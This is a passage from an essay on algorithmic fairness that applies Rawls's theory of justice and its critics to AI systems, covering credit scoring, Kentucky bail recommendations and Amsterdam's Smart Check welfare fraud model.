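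The objection works only if the tools perform equally well and neither could do better for disadvantaged residents. If one had more room for improvement than the other, the principle could distinguish between them. For cases where the objection does work, Loi and colleagues add a test of whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage would pass, but past crime locations often would not, because segregation and poverty helped to concentrate crime in certain areas. Some locations might still pass, since a busy station might attract pickpockets even in a just society. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution in using evidence punitively when it fails the test.

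Suppose a bank lowers Ruth's score because of her address, and addresses predict default only because lenders once refused to serve her district. The address fails the test, while a record of reckless borrowing would probably pass. Refusing a loan is not a punishment, so it is less clear how cautious the bank should be. The test concerns the evidence for a particular prediction, as the view that predictions must themselves be fair requires, but to apply it the bank has to work out what would predict repayment if housing, schools and credit had been just.

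## The view that AI systems belong to the basic structure

It is hard to say whether a bank treated Ruth fairly without asking why people in her position have less money or worse records. One response is to start with institutions and apply the principles Rawls wrote for them to the AI systems they now use. Iason Gabriel defends this approach in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He is a staff research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so his conclusions could apply to his employer's products.

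### Gabriel's argument

Rawls said little about technology. Gabriel counts three mentions of it in *A Theory of Justice*, and the people in the original position do not know how technologically advanced their society is. Marx gave technology a much larger role, but on one prominent reading of Marx, technology drives history and leaves little room for moral choice. Gabriel objects to both approaches because people choose which technologies to build and adopt, and those technologies then change how people live, so the choices can be just or unjust.

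His first premise is that the basic structure consists of sociotechnical systems, meaning stable practices that people and technology produce together. A court that uses risk scores to set bail is one example. The score changes the practice, because judges respond to it and different people go to jail as a result. His second premise is that AI increasingly shapes such practices. Organisations use it to help decide who gets parole, welfare, public housing, loans and insurance, and who sees which job advertisements.

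Credit scoring shows how a tool can change what it measures. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that an engineer's study of a bridge does not change the bridge, but a lender that labels someone a risk charges them more, which makes default more likely. Suppose Ruth can spare £1,500 a year for interest on a £10,000 loan. At 8% she owes £800 and pays it, but at 20% she owes £2,000 and defaults. The lender then records her default as evidence that the score was right.

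Gabriel's last step is to argue that the systems he lists meet both of Rawls's grounds for applying principles of justice to a practice, which are that it plays a role in background justice and that it profoundly affects people's life chances. The systems use a person's past choices to help determine her future options, so they influence how many separate choices add up. A missed payment may lower Ruth's score, a low score may put a car loan out of reach, and without a car she may have to turn down a better job. The effects can also be severe, since agencies use such systems to help decide who loses food subsidies and how much healthcare someone receives.

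One difficulty with the first ground is that taxation maintains background justice by correcting the results of many transactions, whereas a credit score seems closer to the transactions that need correcting. But Rawls included markets in the basic structure, though not each sale. By the same reasoning, a country's system of credit scoring can belong to the structure even if Ruth's score does not.

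Gabriel also disagrees with Lazar and Stone about what makes an algorithm unjust. They hold that a prediction can be unjust apart from its effects. Gabriel thinks an algorithm's moral properties come from the social systems in which people use it, so a model that is harmless in a laboratory could be unjust when a welfare office uses it.

### What Rawls's principles would require of AI

Gabriel begins with publicity, the idea that citizens should be able to know and accept the grounds on which major institutions shape their lives. Secret formulas for hiring or credit make this difficult. He infers that people have a claim to explanations, and that those who develop and deploy such systems must test them before use and describe their performance in nontechnical terms. An organisation also cannot justify these systems by its private goals alone. The bank would need to give Ruth a reason beyond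 higher profits that she could accept as a citizen, perhaps that accurate scores keep credit affordable for people with low incomes.

Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, doubts that algorithms can meet Rawls's standard. Rawls wanted citizens to treat one another as free, which includes seeing one another as capable of revising their aims. Schultz thinks a court fails to do this if it denies bail because an algorithm puts a defendant's chance of fleeing at 75%. But magistrates predicted flight long before they had software, so by this argument they too would have failed to treat defendants as free. Schultz is more convincing when he says that a human decision-maker adds nothing if the score is the only reason she can give. Defendants need a reason they can contest, such as a record of missed court dates.

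Rawls's basic liberties include the rule of law, which requires impartial administration. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that officials violate this requirement when racial prejudice distorts how they apply the rules. Gabriel extends this argument to software that does the same job, and adds that its errors may be worse than an official's because it has the potential to do better. Rawls also allowed the list of liberties to vary with a society's technology, and Gabriel thinks it may now need to include a right to privacy to protect people from invasive surveillance and manipulation.

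Fair equality of opportunity requires more than ignoring race or sex when making a decision. American lawyers distinguish between anticlassification, which aims to stop decision-makers treating people unfairly because of their group, and antisubordination, which aims to end inequality between groups. Gabriel considers antisubordination closer to Rawls. In the earlier hiring example, group A had twice as many qualified applicants as group B. A tool that recognises qualified people equally well in both groups does not narrow this gap. Under antisubordination, an employer would have reason to use the tool to narrow it, perhaps by finding unqualified applicants who would do well on a training course.

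It doesn't follow that every hiring tool must correct for gaps between groups. If poor schools caused a gap, better schools might close it more effectively. Gabriel leaves the details to further research and public discussion, and admits that treating individuals consistently may conflict with achieving similar outcomes for groups.

Gabriel's use of the difference principle is the most demanding part of his argument. Suppose the worst-off people who claim a housing benefit have £9,000 a year, and the government is considering three designs for the software that runs it. The first would cut administrative costs but leave these claimants with £8,800, the second would leave them with £9,300, and the third with £9,600. Gabriel would reject the first however efficient it was, and would also find the second inadequate if the third was feasible. Redistributing money afterwards may not be enough,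 because software that treats claimants as suspects can damage their self-respect, which a later payment does not repair.

However, he asks what a system does for the least advantaged member "of that system", while Rawls was concerned with the least advantaged position in society. The poorest mortgage applicants may be much better off than tenants who could never apply, so a lender could do its best for those applicants without helping the tenants at all. The housing benefit is an easier case because its claimants include many of the poorest people in the country.

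### Search engines and other doubtful cases

Gabriel is less sure about AI outside the major economic and political institutions. Search engines and recommendation systems probably affect people profoundly, since they influence what people believe and want, but he does not treat profound effects as enough for the principles to apply. He finds it unclear whether background justice depends on these systems, and calls the case for extending the principles to them inconclusive.

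Gabriel still thinks that justice constrains these systems from outside. As he reads Rawls, the media are not part of the basic structure, but a society must organise them so that citizens keep roughly equal political influence. He also draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that when a technology affects people greatly enough, they should have a say in decisions about it. A search company might therefore have to consult the public even if the difference principle didn't apply to it.

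### Westerstrand on technology companies

Westerstrand (2025) goes further in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, arguing that companies that provide influential digital systems should take on the responsibilities of basic-structure institutions because they now make decisions that used to face democratic scrutiny. Northpointe, for example, chose the definition of fairness built into COMPAS, then argued about it with ProPublica rather than with courts or defendants. In another of her examples, a Finnish clothing brand printed "human rights" and "diversity" on its shirts, and Instagram's algorithms classed its posts about the shirts as political and hid them from the brand's followers.

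One alternative is to leave companies outside the basic structure and regulate them. Westerstrand gives three replies. The first is that an institution can belong to the structure without the power to make law, since Rawls included the family. The second is that regulation has not worked well enough. Many firms contribute to one system, their combined effects often become clear only after release, and large technology companies lobbied heavily over the European Union's AI Act. The third is that justice and profit need not conflict. Among other evidence, she cites a Deloitte survey in which 89% of executives said their organisations' ethical frameworks supported innovation. But that survey does not show that the executives would give up a profitable product to benefit the poor.

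Westerstrand asks companies first to remove violations of basic liberties and equal opportunity, which she calls passive protection, and then to move on to active protection, which includes designing systems to benefit the least advantaged. They would have to replace business models that conflict with justice and discuss their goals with regulators and citizens in regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings for trying out new systems.

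Her evidence supports some of these claims better than others. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which she cites several times, the tax authorities used a biased algorithm to detect fraud and falsely accused families who were already in difficulty. The scandal shows how much harm an algorithm can do inside a public institution, as Gabriel would expect, but it is no reason to give companies public responsibilities. The lobbying could count for or against giving them such responsibilities, because companies powerful enough to weaken the law may also be powerful enough to decide for themselves what justice requires of them.

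In her undergraduate thesis, *Analyzing the Influence of Big Tech Through the Rawlsian Basic Structure*, Rentala argues that the largest technology companies meet all the usual criteria for belonging to the basic structure, and that in some areas their effects are more profound and coercive than the state's. Yet she concludes that they should not count as part of the structure and that the state should regulate them instead.

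Even if an AI system belongs to the basic structure, that doesn't settle who is responsible for making it just. Markets belong to the structure, but Rawls did not ask each trader to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Similarly, a company could run a credit-scoring system that belongs to the structure while parliament remained responsible for making that system just.

Business ethicists had already debated whether firms belong to the basic structure. Singer (2015), in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance*, argues that they do not, and that Rawls's inability to say more about them is a weakness of his theory. Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013), in *Corporate Institutions in a Weakened Welfare State*, think the boundary of the basic structure should move as welfare states decline. If a government stops providing pensions and people come to depend on their employers for them,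 company pension schemes take over a public function. That is a better reason to include some firms than their size or fame.

### Lazar on algorithmic intermediaries

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, offers a way to describe these companies' power. He uses the term "algorithmic intermediary" for a computational system that carries communication or dealings between people and can adjust how it does so as they use it. Examples include social media, online marketplaces, search engines, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. For Lazar, power is roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires.

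He describes three ways in which intermediaries affect power. The owner of an online marketplace, for example, has power over sellers, because a lower place in the search results can ruin a business. The marketplace also changes the power its users have over one another, for instance by letting customers post reviews that sellers cannot remove. Over time, it can change the wider economy, as trade moves from shops to a market whose rules one company writes.

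Lazar thinks algorithmic intermediaries are unusual because they combine the reach of a social structure with the flexibility of an individual agent. Laws and languages also structure what people can do, but nobody can quickly change them at will. A human matchmaker can adapt to each client but has only a few clients. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, could change what vast numbers of people saw by deciding to make politically divisive posts spread less in Facebook's News Feed. This makes it easier to say who is responsible than with most structural injustice, which no particular person could put right.

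Lazar argues that such power is justified only if its holders use it for good ends, follow proper procedures and have a right to it. He thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, often does well on the first two conditions. But its authority comes only from the company's decision to create it, and he thinks authority to govern must come from the people governed, through democratic procedures. This adds an important requirement to Gabriel's account, because a marketplace could do as much as possible for its poorest sellers and still be objectionable if they had no say in its rules.

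Lazar appeals to individual liberty, people's standing as equals, and their collective control over the terms on which they live, rather than to the basic structure. He also does not count software as an intermediary if it only supplies analysis to officials, such as a tool that gives a risk score to a judge deciding on bail. This excludes the public systems that are Gabriel's clearest examples. Gabriel is unsure whether many of the platforms that most concern Lazar belong to the basic structure.

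### Is a technology an institution?

A critic may say that placing AI systems in the basic structure confuses tools with institutions. An institution in Rawls's sense is a public system of rules, whereas a trained model is a large collection of numbers. On this view, justice applies to the welfare office that uses the model and to the law that permits it, but not to the model.

Gabriel can accept most of this, because he is talking about practices that combine people and technology. But the software may contain the rule that people actually live under. Suppose a law promises disabled people home care "according to need", and a program converts their answers to a questionnaire into a number of hours a week. Nobody can judge whether the care system is just without examining that program, because the law does not say how many hours anyone will get. The program belongs to the structure as a tax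 table belongs to the tax system. If the agency replaced it with another program that gave everybody the same hours, the original would no longer belong to the structure, although its code would not have changed.

So the objection is right about models considered on their own but wrong about systems in use. A minister therefore can't escape responsibility for unjust cuts in home care by saying that a supplier wrote the program, since the program is part of the minister's institution.

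### From a constitution to a model's outputs

Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects to deriving constraints on a model's outputs directly from Rawls's two principles, as some researchers do. He calls this "too big a jump", because the principles govern such things as a society's constitution. He accepts that Gabriel argues for including AI in the basic structure rather than assuming it, but he thinks Rawls's theory is poorly suited to single unfair results. One of his examples is an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured men because the company had trained it on the CVs of people it had already hired, most of whom were men.

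Rawls described some steps that such researchers leave out. In *A Theory of Justice* he imagines people first choosing principles, then a constitution, and then laws, which judges and officials then apply to particular cases. He assigned the difference principle mainly to the lawmaking stage. A legislature might use it to decide what a benefits programme should achieve and which kinds of software the agency may buy. An official who receives a claim from Ruth should apply the rules impartially, without asking which answer would most help the country's least advantaged group. If software does the official's job, the same limit should apply to it.

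This answers Silva's objection to Gabriel's general view, since its principles can govern the design of a programme without dictating each output. It does not help anyone who wants to turn the difference principle into a formula for training a model. Rawls can also say more about a single biased result than Silva claims. A biased decision by a public agency would violate the rule of law, which the first principle protects. Amazon is a private company, so Rawls would deal with its tool less directly, through laws against discrimination.

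### Cohen's dilemma applied to AI

Cohen's dilemma also applies to AI systems. If only legally coercive institutions belong to the basic structure, then the benefits agency's software belongs to it and a dominant search engine does not, even if the search engine has a greater effect on people's prospects. Westerstrand tries to avoid this result by arguing that social media companies coerce people too, because they can delete posts and ban users. But a pub can also ban a customer. How serious a ban is depends on how much the person loses and whether there is anywhere else to go, so this argument still relies on effects.

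If profound effects are enough to place a choice in the basic structure, the structure could include writing a novel that changes how millions of people think about marriage, or moving a factory's production elsewhere and ruining a town. It would then no longer leave people free to pursue their own aims under fair rules, which was a large part of its purpose. Gabriel avoids this by also asking about background justice. But Cohen could reply that customs about pay and housework also affect background justice, and that people sustain those customs by their everyday choices.

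Andrew Williams's test, which counts rules as part of the basic structure only if people can know and check them, is not much help with AI. Under this test, a company could keep its ranking formula out of the basic structure by keeping it secret, which is the opposite of what Gabriel wants from publicity. It makes more sense to require publicity of systems that already belong to the basic structure than to make publicity a condition of belonging.

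A better test combines the criteria that Abizadeh separates. A system in use belongs to the basic structure only if it helps to set the general terms on which people obtain rights, opportunities or income, greatly affects their prospects, and is very hard for them to avoid. Legal coercion is one reason people can't avoid something, but there can be others. The novelist sets no terms for anyone. The factory owner does great damage, but acts under property and employment laws that apply to other owners too.

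Some private choices pass the test. When a company controls the only marketplace where small traders can reach customers, its chief executive's decision about search rankings sets the terms on which they all earn a living. One person can rewrite the rule here, whereas the custom in Cohen's family example changes only when many couples change what they do. Followers of Rawls can accept this conclusion, since they already expect legislators to consider justice when they make rules for everyone. The conclusion gives Cohen less than he wanted, because an ordinary trader's decision about what to charge is still outside the structure.

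In *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics* (2020), Brian Berkey argues that principles of justice can bind corporations whether or not they belong to the basic structure. Rentala quotes his example of dozens of large companies that voluntarily hire many more poor people and pay them better. Poverty falls sharply, but no institution has changed, so Berkey thinks Rawlsians can't call the result more just. If he is right, a company can't escape the demands of justice by showing that its software is outside the basic structure. Whether the software is part of that structure would still matter for deciding what the public may demand of the software itself, such as open rules and democratic control.

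### Three cases

| | State benefits system | One small firm's screening tool | General assistant with a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it set general terms for rights, opportunities or income? | Yes | No, only for the firm's own vacancies | Not in most uses |
| Does it greatly affect people's prospects? | Yes, for those who depend on benefits | Rarely | In some uses |
| Is it very costly to avoid? | Yes | No | Not while good alternatives exist |
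| Does it belong? | Yes | No | Not as a whole |

The benefits system clearly belongs to the basic structure because claimants cannot go to a rival agency, and a wrong decision can leave them unable to pay the rent. Its software also belongs if it affects who receives money or whom officials investigate, as the Dutch algorithm did, but not if it only prints the letters.

A small firm's hiring tool does not reach far enough for Gabriel's argument to apply to it. If a firm with twelve employees fills three posts a year, its tool may treat an applicant badly, and she can complain about that, but she can also apply elsewhere. The answer could change if most employers in her trade bought the same tool, because she would then get the same low score at one firm after another. The small firm's copy of the tool would be the same as before, but the practice of screening everyone this way would belong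 to the basic structure, and legislators could do more about it than the firm could.

The assistant is the hardest case because its reach is much greater than its typical effect. A billion people using it to plan meals and tidy up emails would not make it part of the basic structure. Other uses matter more, such as advice about a job application or a summary of the news before an election. On Lazar's account, the assistant also governs its users to some extent, because the company and the model determine what people can do with it. That is a good reason to ask who chose the rules. But users who dislike the rules can try a competitor or do without, unless schools, employers and public offices begin to assume that everyone has the same assistant.

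It is also unclear which society's basic structure the assistant would belong to. As Abizadeh notes, Rawls wrote his principles for a single society, but the assistant's billion users live in many. The least advantaged group in Norway is not the least advantaged group among those users. Westerstrand accepts that her framework does not settle how to govern such systems globally. Each country could still apply its principles to how its own institutions use the assistant, but no country could decide alone how the company should design it for everyone.

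*Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses a proposal to treat access to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as one of Rawls's primary goods, like income. Justice would then require that everyone can use an agent good enough to make a real difference, even if some people have better ones. A government might provide a public agent or subsidise private ones. On this approach, the assistant is more like income or education than a court, and the institutions that determine who gets access to it belong to the basic structure, rather than the assistant itself.

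The two approaches are compatible, because the same assistant can be both a good that people need and part of an institution they can't avoid. If a city allowed people to claim housing benefit only through one company's assistant, that service would belong to the basic structure from its first day, even if only a thousand people used it.

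## The view that only the whole decision-making institution can be fair

A court or a benefits office can treat people unfairly whether or not it belongs to the basic structure, and its software only partly determines how it treats them. Some writers therefore think we should judge the organisation as a whole. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) states this view most directly in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* A category error is the mistake of ascribing to something a property that things of its kind can't have, such as saying that the number seven has a weight.

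Someone who asks whether an algorithm is fair might be asking about its statistics, such as its error rates, which Narayanan thinks are only loosely connected with what happens to people. Or she might be asking whether the system that makes the decisions treats people fairly. Studying the algorithm alone cannot answer the second question, because she also needs to know about the organisation, the people it makes decisions about and the society around them. Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, the field he criticises, and calls the experience "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

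### COMPAS without the racial disparity

ProPublica's reporters found that COMPAS, a risk-scoring program, wrongly labelled black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white ones. Narayanan asks whether it would be just for courts to use the scores when deciding who stays in jail before trial if the reporters had found no disparity.

Several objections would remain. Jailing people for crimes they might commit arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants who can't understand a score can't challenge it. Communities that already have many members in jail bear extra burdens when courts jail more. The software may also delay deeper reforms. Narayanan doesn't insist that all these objections are right, but argues that they matter and that the debate about disparities has overshadowed them. Most of them don't depend on how one defendant fares compared with another,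 so fairness metrics can't detect the problems they raise, just as they can't detect the harm in Michelson's example of overpriced posters.

The objection that scores are hard to challenge applies to the court at least as much as to the software. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), most American courts now use such tools in pretrial decisions, and the hearings last between two and five minutes. Even if a score is accurate, a defendant can hardly question it in that time. A court could help her without changing the software by giving her a lawyer and half an hour to question the score.

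The thought experiment shows that equal error rates are not enough to make the use of COMPAS just. Unequal error rates may still be harmful, because a court can be unjust for several reasons at once.

### Hiring tools that pass their audits

Narayanan's main example from business is automated hiring. Some companies sell software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews, or from games in which applicants decide how long to wait before popping a virtual balloon. Sellers often advertise that their products have passed bias audits. But as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent investigators check whether the scores predict how well people do the job. Journalists who tested a video tool called Retorio found that it gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to the video.

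A useless tool can pass a bias audit. Suppose a tool chooses applicants for interviews by lottery, giving each a 30% chance whatever their abilities. It satisfies individual fairness because everyone has the same chance. It also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds because, on average, it selects 30% of each group, and 30% of both the qualified and the unqualified people within each group.

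Narayanan thinks such tools harm people even if they treat every group alike, because having to perform for a machine and guess how to pass is demeaning. Employers mostly use them for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. The harm therefore falls mainly on people with lower incomes. An audit of one employer's tool will not reveal this disparity, since everyone who applies for that job has to use the same tool.

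Narayanan calls fairness audits "a bandage for a bandage". Many employers don't know how to tell who will do a job well, and hiring software lets them avoid admitting it. An audit corrects the software without solving the original problem. His evidence that the software doesn't work is weaker than his evidence that nobody has shown it does. But he needs only the second claim to conclude that a bias audit can't show that a hiring process treats people well.

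### Goals, policies and individual rulings

Narayanan proposes that researchers study what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies. He uses "bureaucracy" to mean any public or private organisation in which senior people make policies and other staff apply them to particular cases. A bureaucracy is algorithmic when software does part of this work. He considers them at three levels: their goals, their policies and their rulings on individual cases.

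The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials find out how much they value safety or freedom by comparing particular policies and seeing which they prefer, rather than by agreeing on goals first and then working out the best policy. A machine-learning model, however, needs a precise goal before training starts. If officials can't supply one, engineers may choose whatever is easiest to measure. Narayanan believes something similar has happened with organ transplants, where algorithms have put maximising total benefit ahead of other moral considerations, apparently without much public debate.

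Policies include the threshold at which a risk score leads to action. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. An agency could also spend less on prediction, since under some conditions a welfare office does more good by helping more people than by paying for a model that ranks them more accurately.

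Narayanan stresses that no policy can anticipate every case that needs a ruling. A Facebook moderator once found a photograph of a black child with a white family, with a caption saying that every home needs a pet. Facebook prohibited dehumanising posts, but she could not persuade her manager to remove this one, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together. Discretion would have helped here, but it does not always improve decisions. In one study Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges did better than an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it.

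Cohen's argument about personal choice applies within these organisations. Two courts with the same rules and software can treat defendants differently because their judges use their discretion differently.

### How Kentucky's judges changed the effect of a score

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law added a recommendation to the risk predictions that judges already received for each defendant. The recommendation was not to require money for release, and it was given only for defendants with risk scores below 14. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

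Using about 142,000 cases, Albright measured how much more often judges decided against money bail for lower-scoring defendants after the law took effect, then subtracted any change for high-scoring defendants, whom the recommendation did not cover. The recommendation increased the share of defendants without money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among black defendants. Before the law, the overall shares were almost the same, at 31% and 30%.

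Individual judges did not need to treat black and white defendants differently to produce this result. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, three-quarters of the racial difference disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Judges in places with more black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are black, while in a few more than 30% are.

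Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 black defendants, and another has 50 of each. At first, the judge in each county releases 30% of each group without money bail. After the law takes effect, the first judge raises this to 50% for both groups and the second changes nothing. Across the two counties, 60 of 140 white defendants (43%) and 20 of 60 black defendants (33%) now avoid money bail. Each judge releases both groups at the same rate, but their combined decisions create a gap of almost ten points.

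Albright suggests that Kentucky's elected judges find a lenient decision less risky when they can point to an official recommendation, and that the recommendation protects them less in racially mixed areas. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The study is good evidence for Narayanan's view that an algorithm's effects depend on the people who use it. The scoring method did not change in 2011, so a test of the scores alone would not have detected the new racial gap. But the scores mattered too. Black defendants had a higher average score than white defendants, mainly because they were more likely to have missed court dates or to have earlier convictions. If every judge had always followed the recommendation, black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, compared with the actual gap of 9.3 points.

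### Structural injustice and Mandy's loan

Narayanan looks at whole organisations, but even a well-run organisation can help to keep an unjust society as it is. Iris Marion Young explains how in her account of structural injustice. In her view, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups at risk of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power over them or a wide range of opportunities. This usually doesn't require anyone to intend it or break the rules. Structures include laws, habits and physical things such as roads and buildings, all of which limit what people can do.

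In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) uses Young's account to criticise fairness metrics. She argues that most of them are local principles of distributive justice, because they concern how one system shares out loans, jobs or accurate predictions. She imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company has driven up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more, and she can't afford to rent anywhere else. The company responds to public anger by offering cheap loans through an algorithm that satisfies an equal-opportunity metric. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice.

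The loan probably leaves Mandy with debts she can't repay, while rents stay as high as before. Kasirzadeh concludes that the fairness of the loan decision is largely irrelevant. She still treats distributive justice as complementary to structural justice, but she thinks no one can tell whether a fair distribution matters much morally without looking at the injustices the algorithm is part of.

The example is a stronger objection to local metrics than to distributive justice in general. Mandy lacks money and a secure home, so her situation would also be unjust under a theory that compared everyone's whole share of income and housing. Responsibility is also easier to assign here than in many cases of structural injustice, because one powerful company did so much to raise the rents.

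On Young's view, everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. How much each person should do depends on their power, their privileges, their interest in change and their ability to organise with others. The company can do much more than Mandy's neighbours, who may be able to do little besides campaign. Kasirzadeh adds that the people who choose the company's fairness metric should also ask whether that metric contributes to structural injustice.

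### Accurate predictions in an unjust society

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, explain how a lender can contribute to structural injustice even if its predictions are accurate. They imagine a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare, and a couple in a district with poor schools where lenders once refused to do business. Another applicant is just as likely to default but has suffered no comparable injustice. A model based only on risk will treat them all alike.

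Unjust conditions affect both the information the model uses and the outcome it predicts. They help to explain why the couple live where they do and why they might default. The couple's address is a good predictor only as long as those conditions last. Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because many other facts are related to race. In American cities, even average temperature can be, since districts where lenders refused to operate are now hotter because they have fewer trees and more pavement.

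Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach therefore count the human response to a prediction as part of the procedure. Before deciding how to treat an applicant, a loan officer should look beyond the score and find out whether she could offer other terms and how much harm a refusal would do. If she is reasonably certain that injustice has disadvantaged the applicant, she should offer a lower rate than she would to someone with the same score and no such history. If she is unsure, she should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt while she learns more.

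This could work well for Ruth, who could afford her loan at 8% but not at 20%. It would not help Mandy if she would default at any rate the lender could offer. A lender also has limited money, and may reasonably ask why it should pay for injustices that other people caused. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that caution makes decisions slower, but they think procedural injustice on a massive scale is much worse than inefficiency.

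Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, makes a similar argument about courts. A tool that predicted perfectly which defendants would commit another crime would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. But Green argues that discrimination has created conditions in which black Americans are more likely to commit crimes, so courts that followed the tool would jail a larger share of black defendants. They would in effect punish black communities for conditions that others had unjustly imposed on them.

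Green calls the usual approach "formal" fairness because it covers only the moment of decision. His "substantive" fairness also covers what happens before and after. Governments can reduce the differences between groups that exist before a decision, for instance by improving education and housing. They can also make an unfavourable decision less harmful. Green reports that reoffending did not increase in several places that stopped seeking to detain people accused of misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. This is encouraging, but it isn't conclusive without a comparison to similar places that kept the old policy. Courts could also respond to high risk with support instead of jail. If the usual response were help with transport to court, a false positive would do the defendant very little harm.

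Green describes these reforms as an escape from the impossibility results, though he does not dispute the theorems. The conflict between the metrics would disappear if the groups came to have equal base rates, and it would hardly matter if high scores did not lead to harm. A judge who has to decide a case now, when base rates are unequal and a high score can lead to jail, still faces the conflict. Green accepts formal methods where neither unjust differences nor harmful consequences are a serious concern, but he expects such cases to be uncommon among high-stakes decisions.

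### How these critics differ from Rawls

Rawls compares the shares of rights, opportunities, income and other primary goods that institutions give to people in different positions. Young and the writers who draw on her also ask who has power over whom. Suppose two tenants have equal incomes and identical flats, but only one has a landlord who can evict her whenever he likes. She has to be careful not to annoy him, even if he never uses this power, so her relationship with her landlord is worse than the other tenant's.

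Rawls can explain some of the wrong here. Primary goods include rights, so his theory can treat the missing right to stay as a smaller share of those goods. But he mostly relied on background institutions to correct the unfair results of many separate transactions, while Young gives everyone who contributes to those results a share of the responsibility. These critics also start from existing injustice, rather than from a just society, and ask how to reduce it.

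Narayanan also differs from Rawls in that he offers no principles of justice for organisations. In 2016 white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods by cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the result was unjust because it perpetuated earlier inequalities, but he doubts that scholars can determine how much of the gap Amazon should remove. He would leave that to democratic politics, including public debate outside elections. But citizens still need reasons for preferring one answer to another, and Rawls meant his principles to provide them.

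### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department tried unusually hard to make an algorithm fair. Its caseworkers check new welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

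Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw studied the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city gave them its code and ran their tests on applicants' records, which privacy law prevented it from sharing. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, but not their gender, nationality or age. Engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article.

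The city also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
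| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures, the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. By the last, it was harder on Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure, called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. If p is the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, then:

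False positive share = FPR × (1 − p)

In these figures, 1 − p was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7% and nothing else had changed, their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. So a non-Dutch person with a faultless application would still have been more likely to be investigated needlessly.

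The city next tried the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found different biases, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

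To correct the model, engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. They did the opposite for applications that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal. But the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

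Between June and August 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

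Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The excess of investigations is easier to explain. Over half the training cases deserved investigation, a much larger share than among ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold too low. Chance may explain part of the reversal. For example, if half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 72 men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women, and a gap of 16 people could easily arise by chance. The model's success in testing did not carry over to real use in the pilot, but this doesn't prove that no city could build a fair model.

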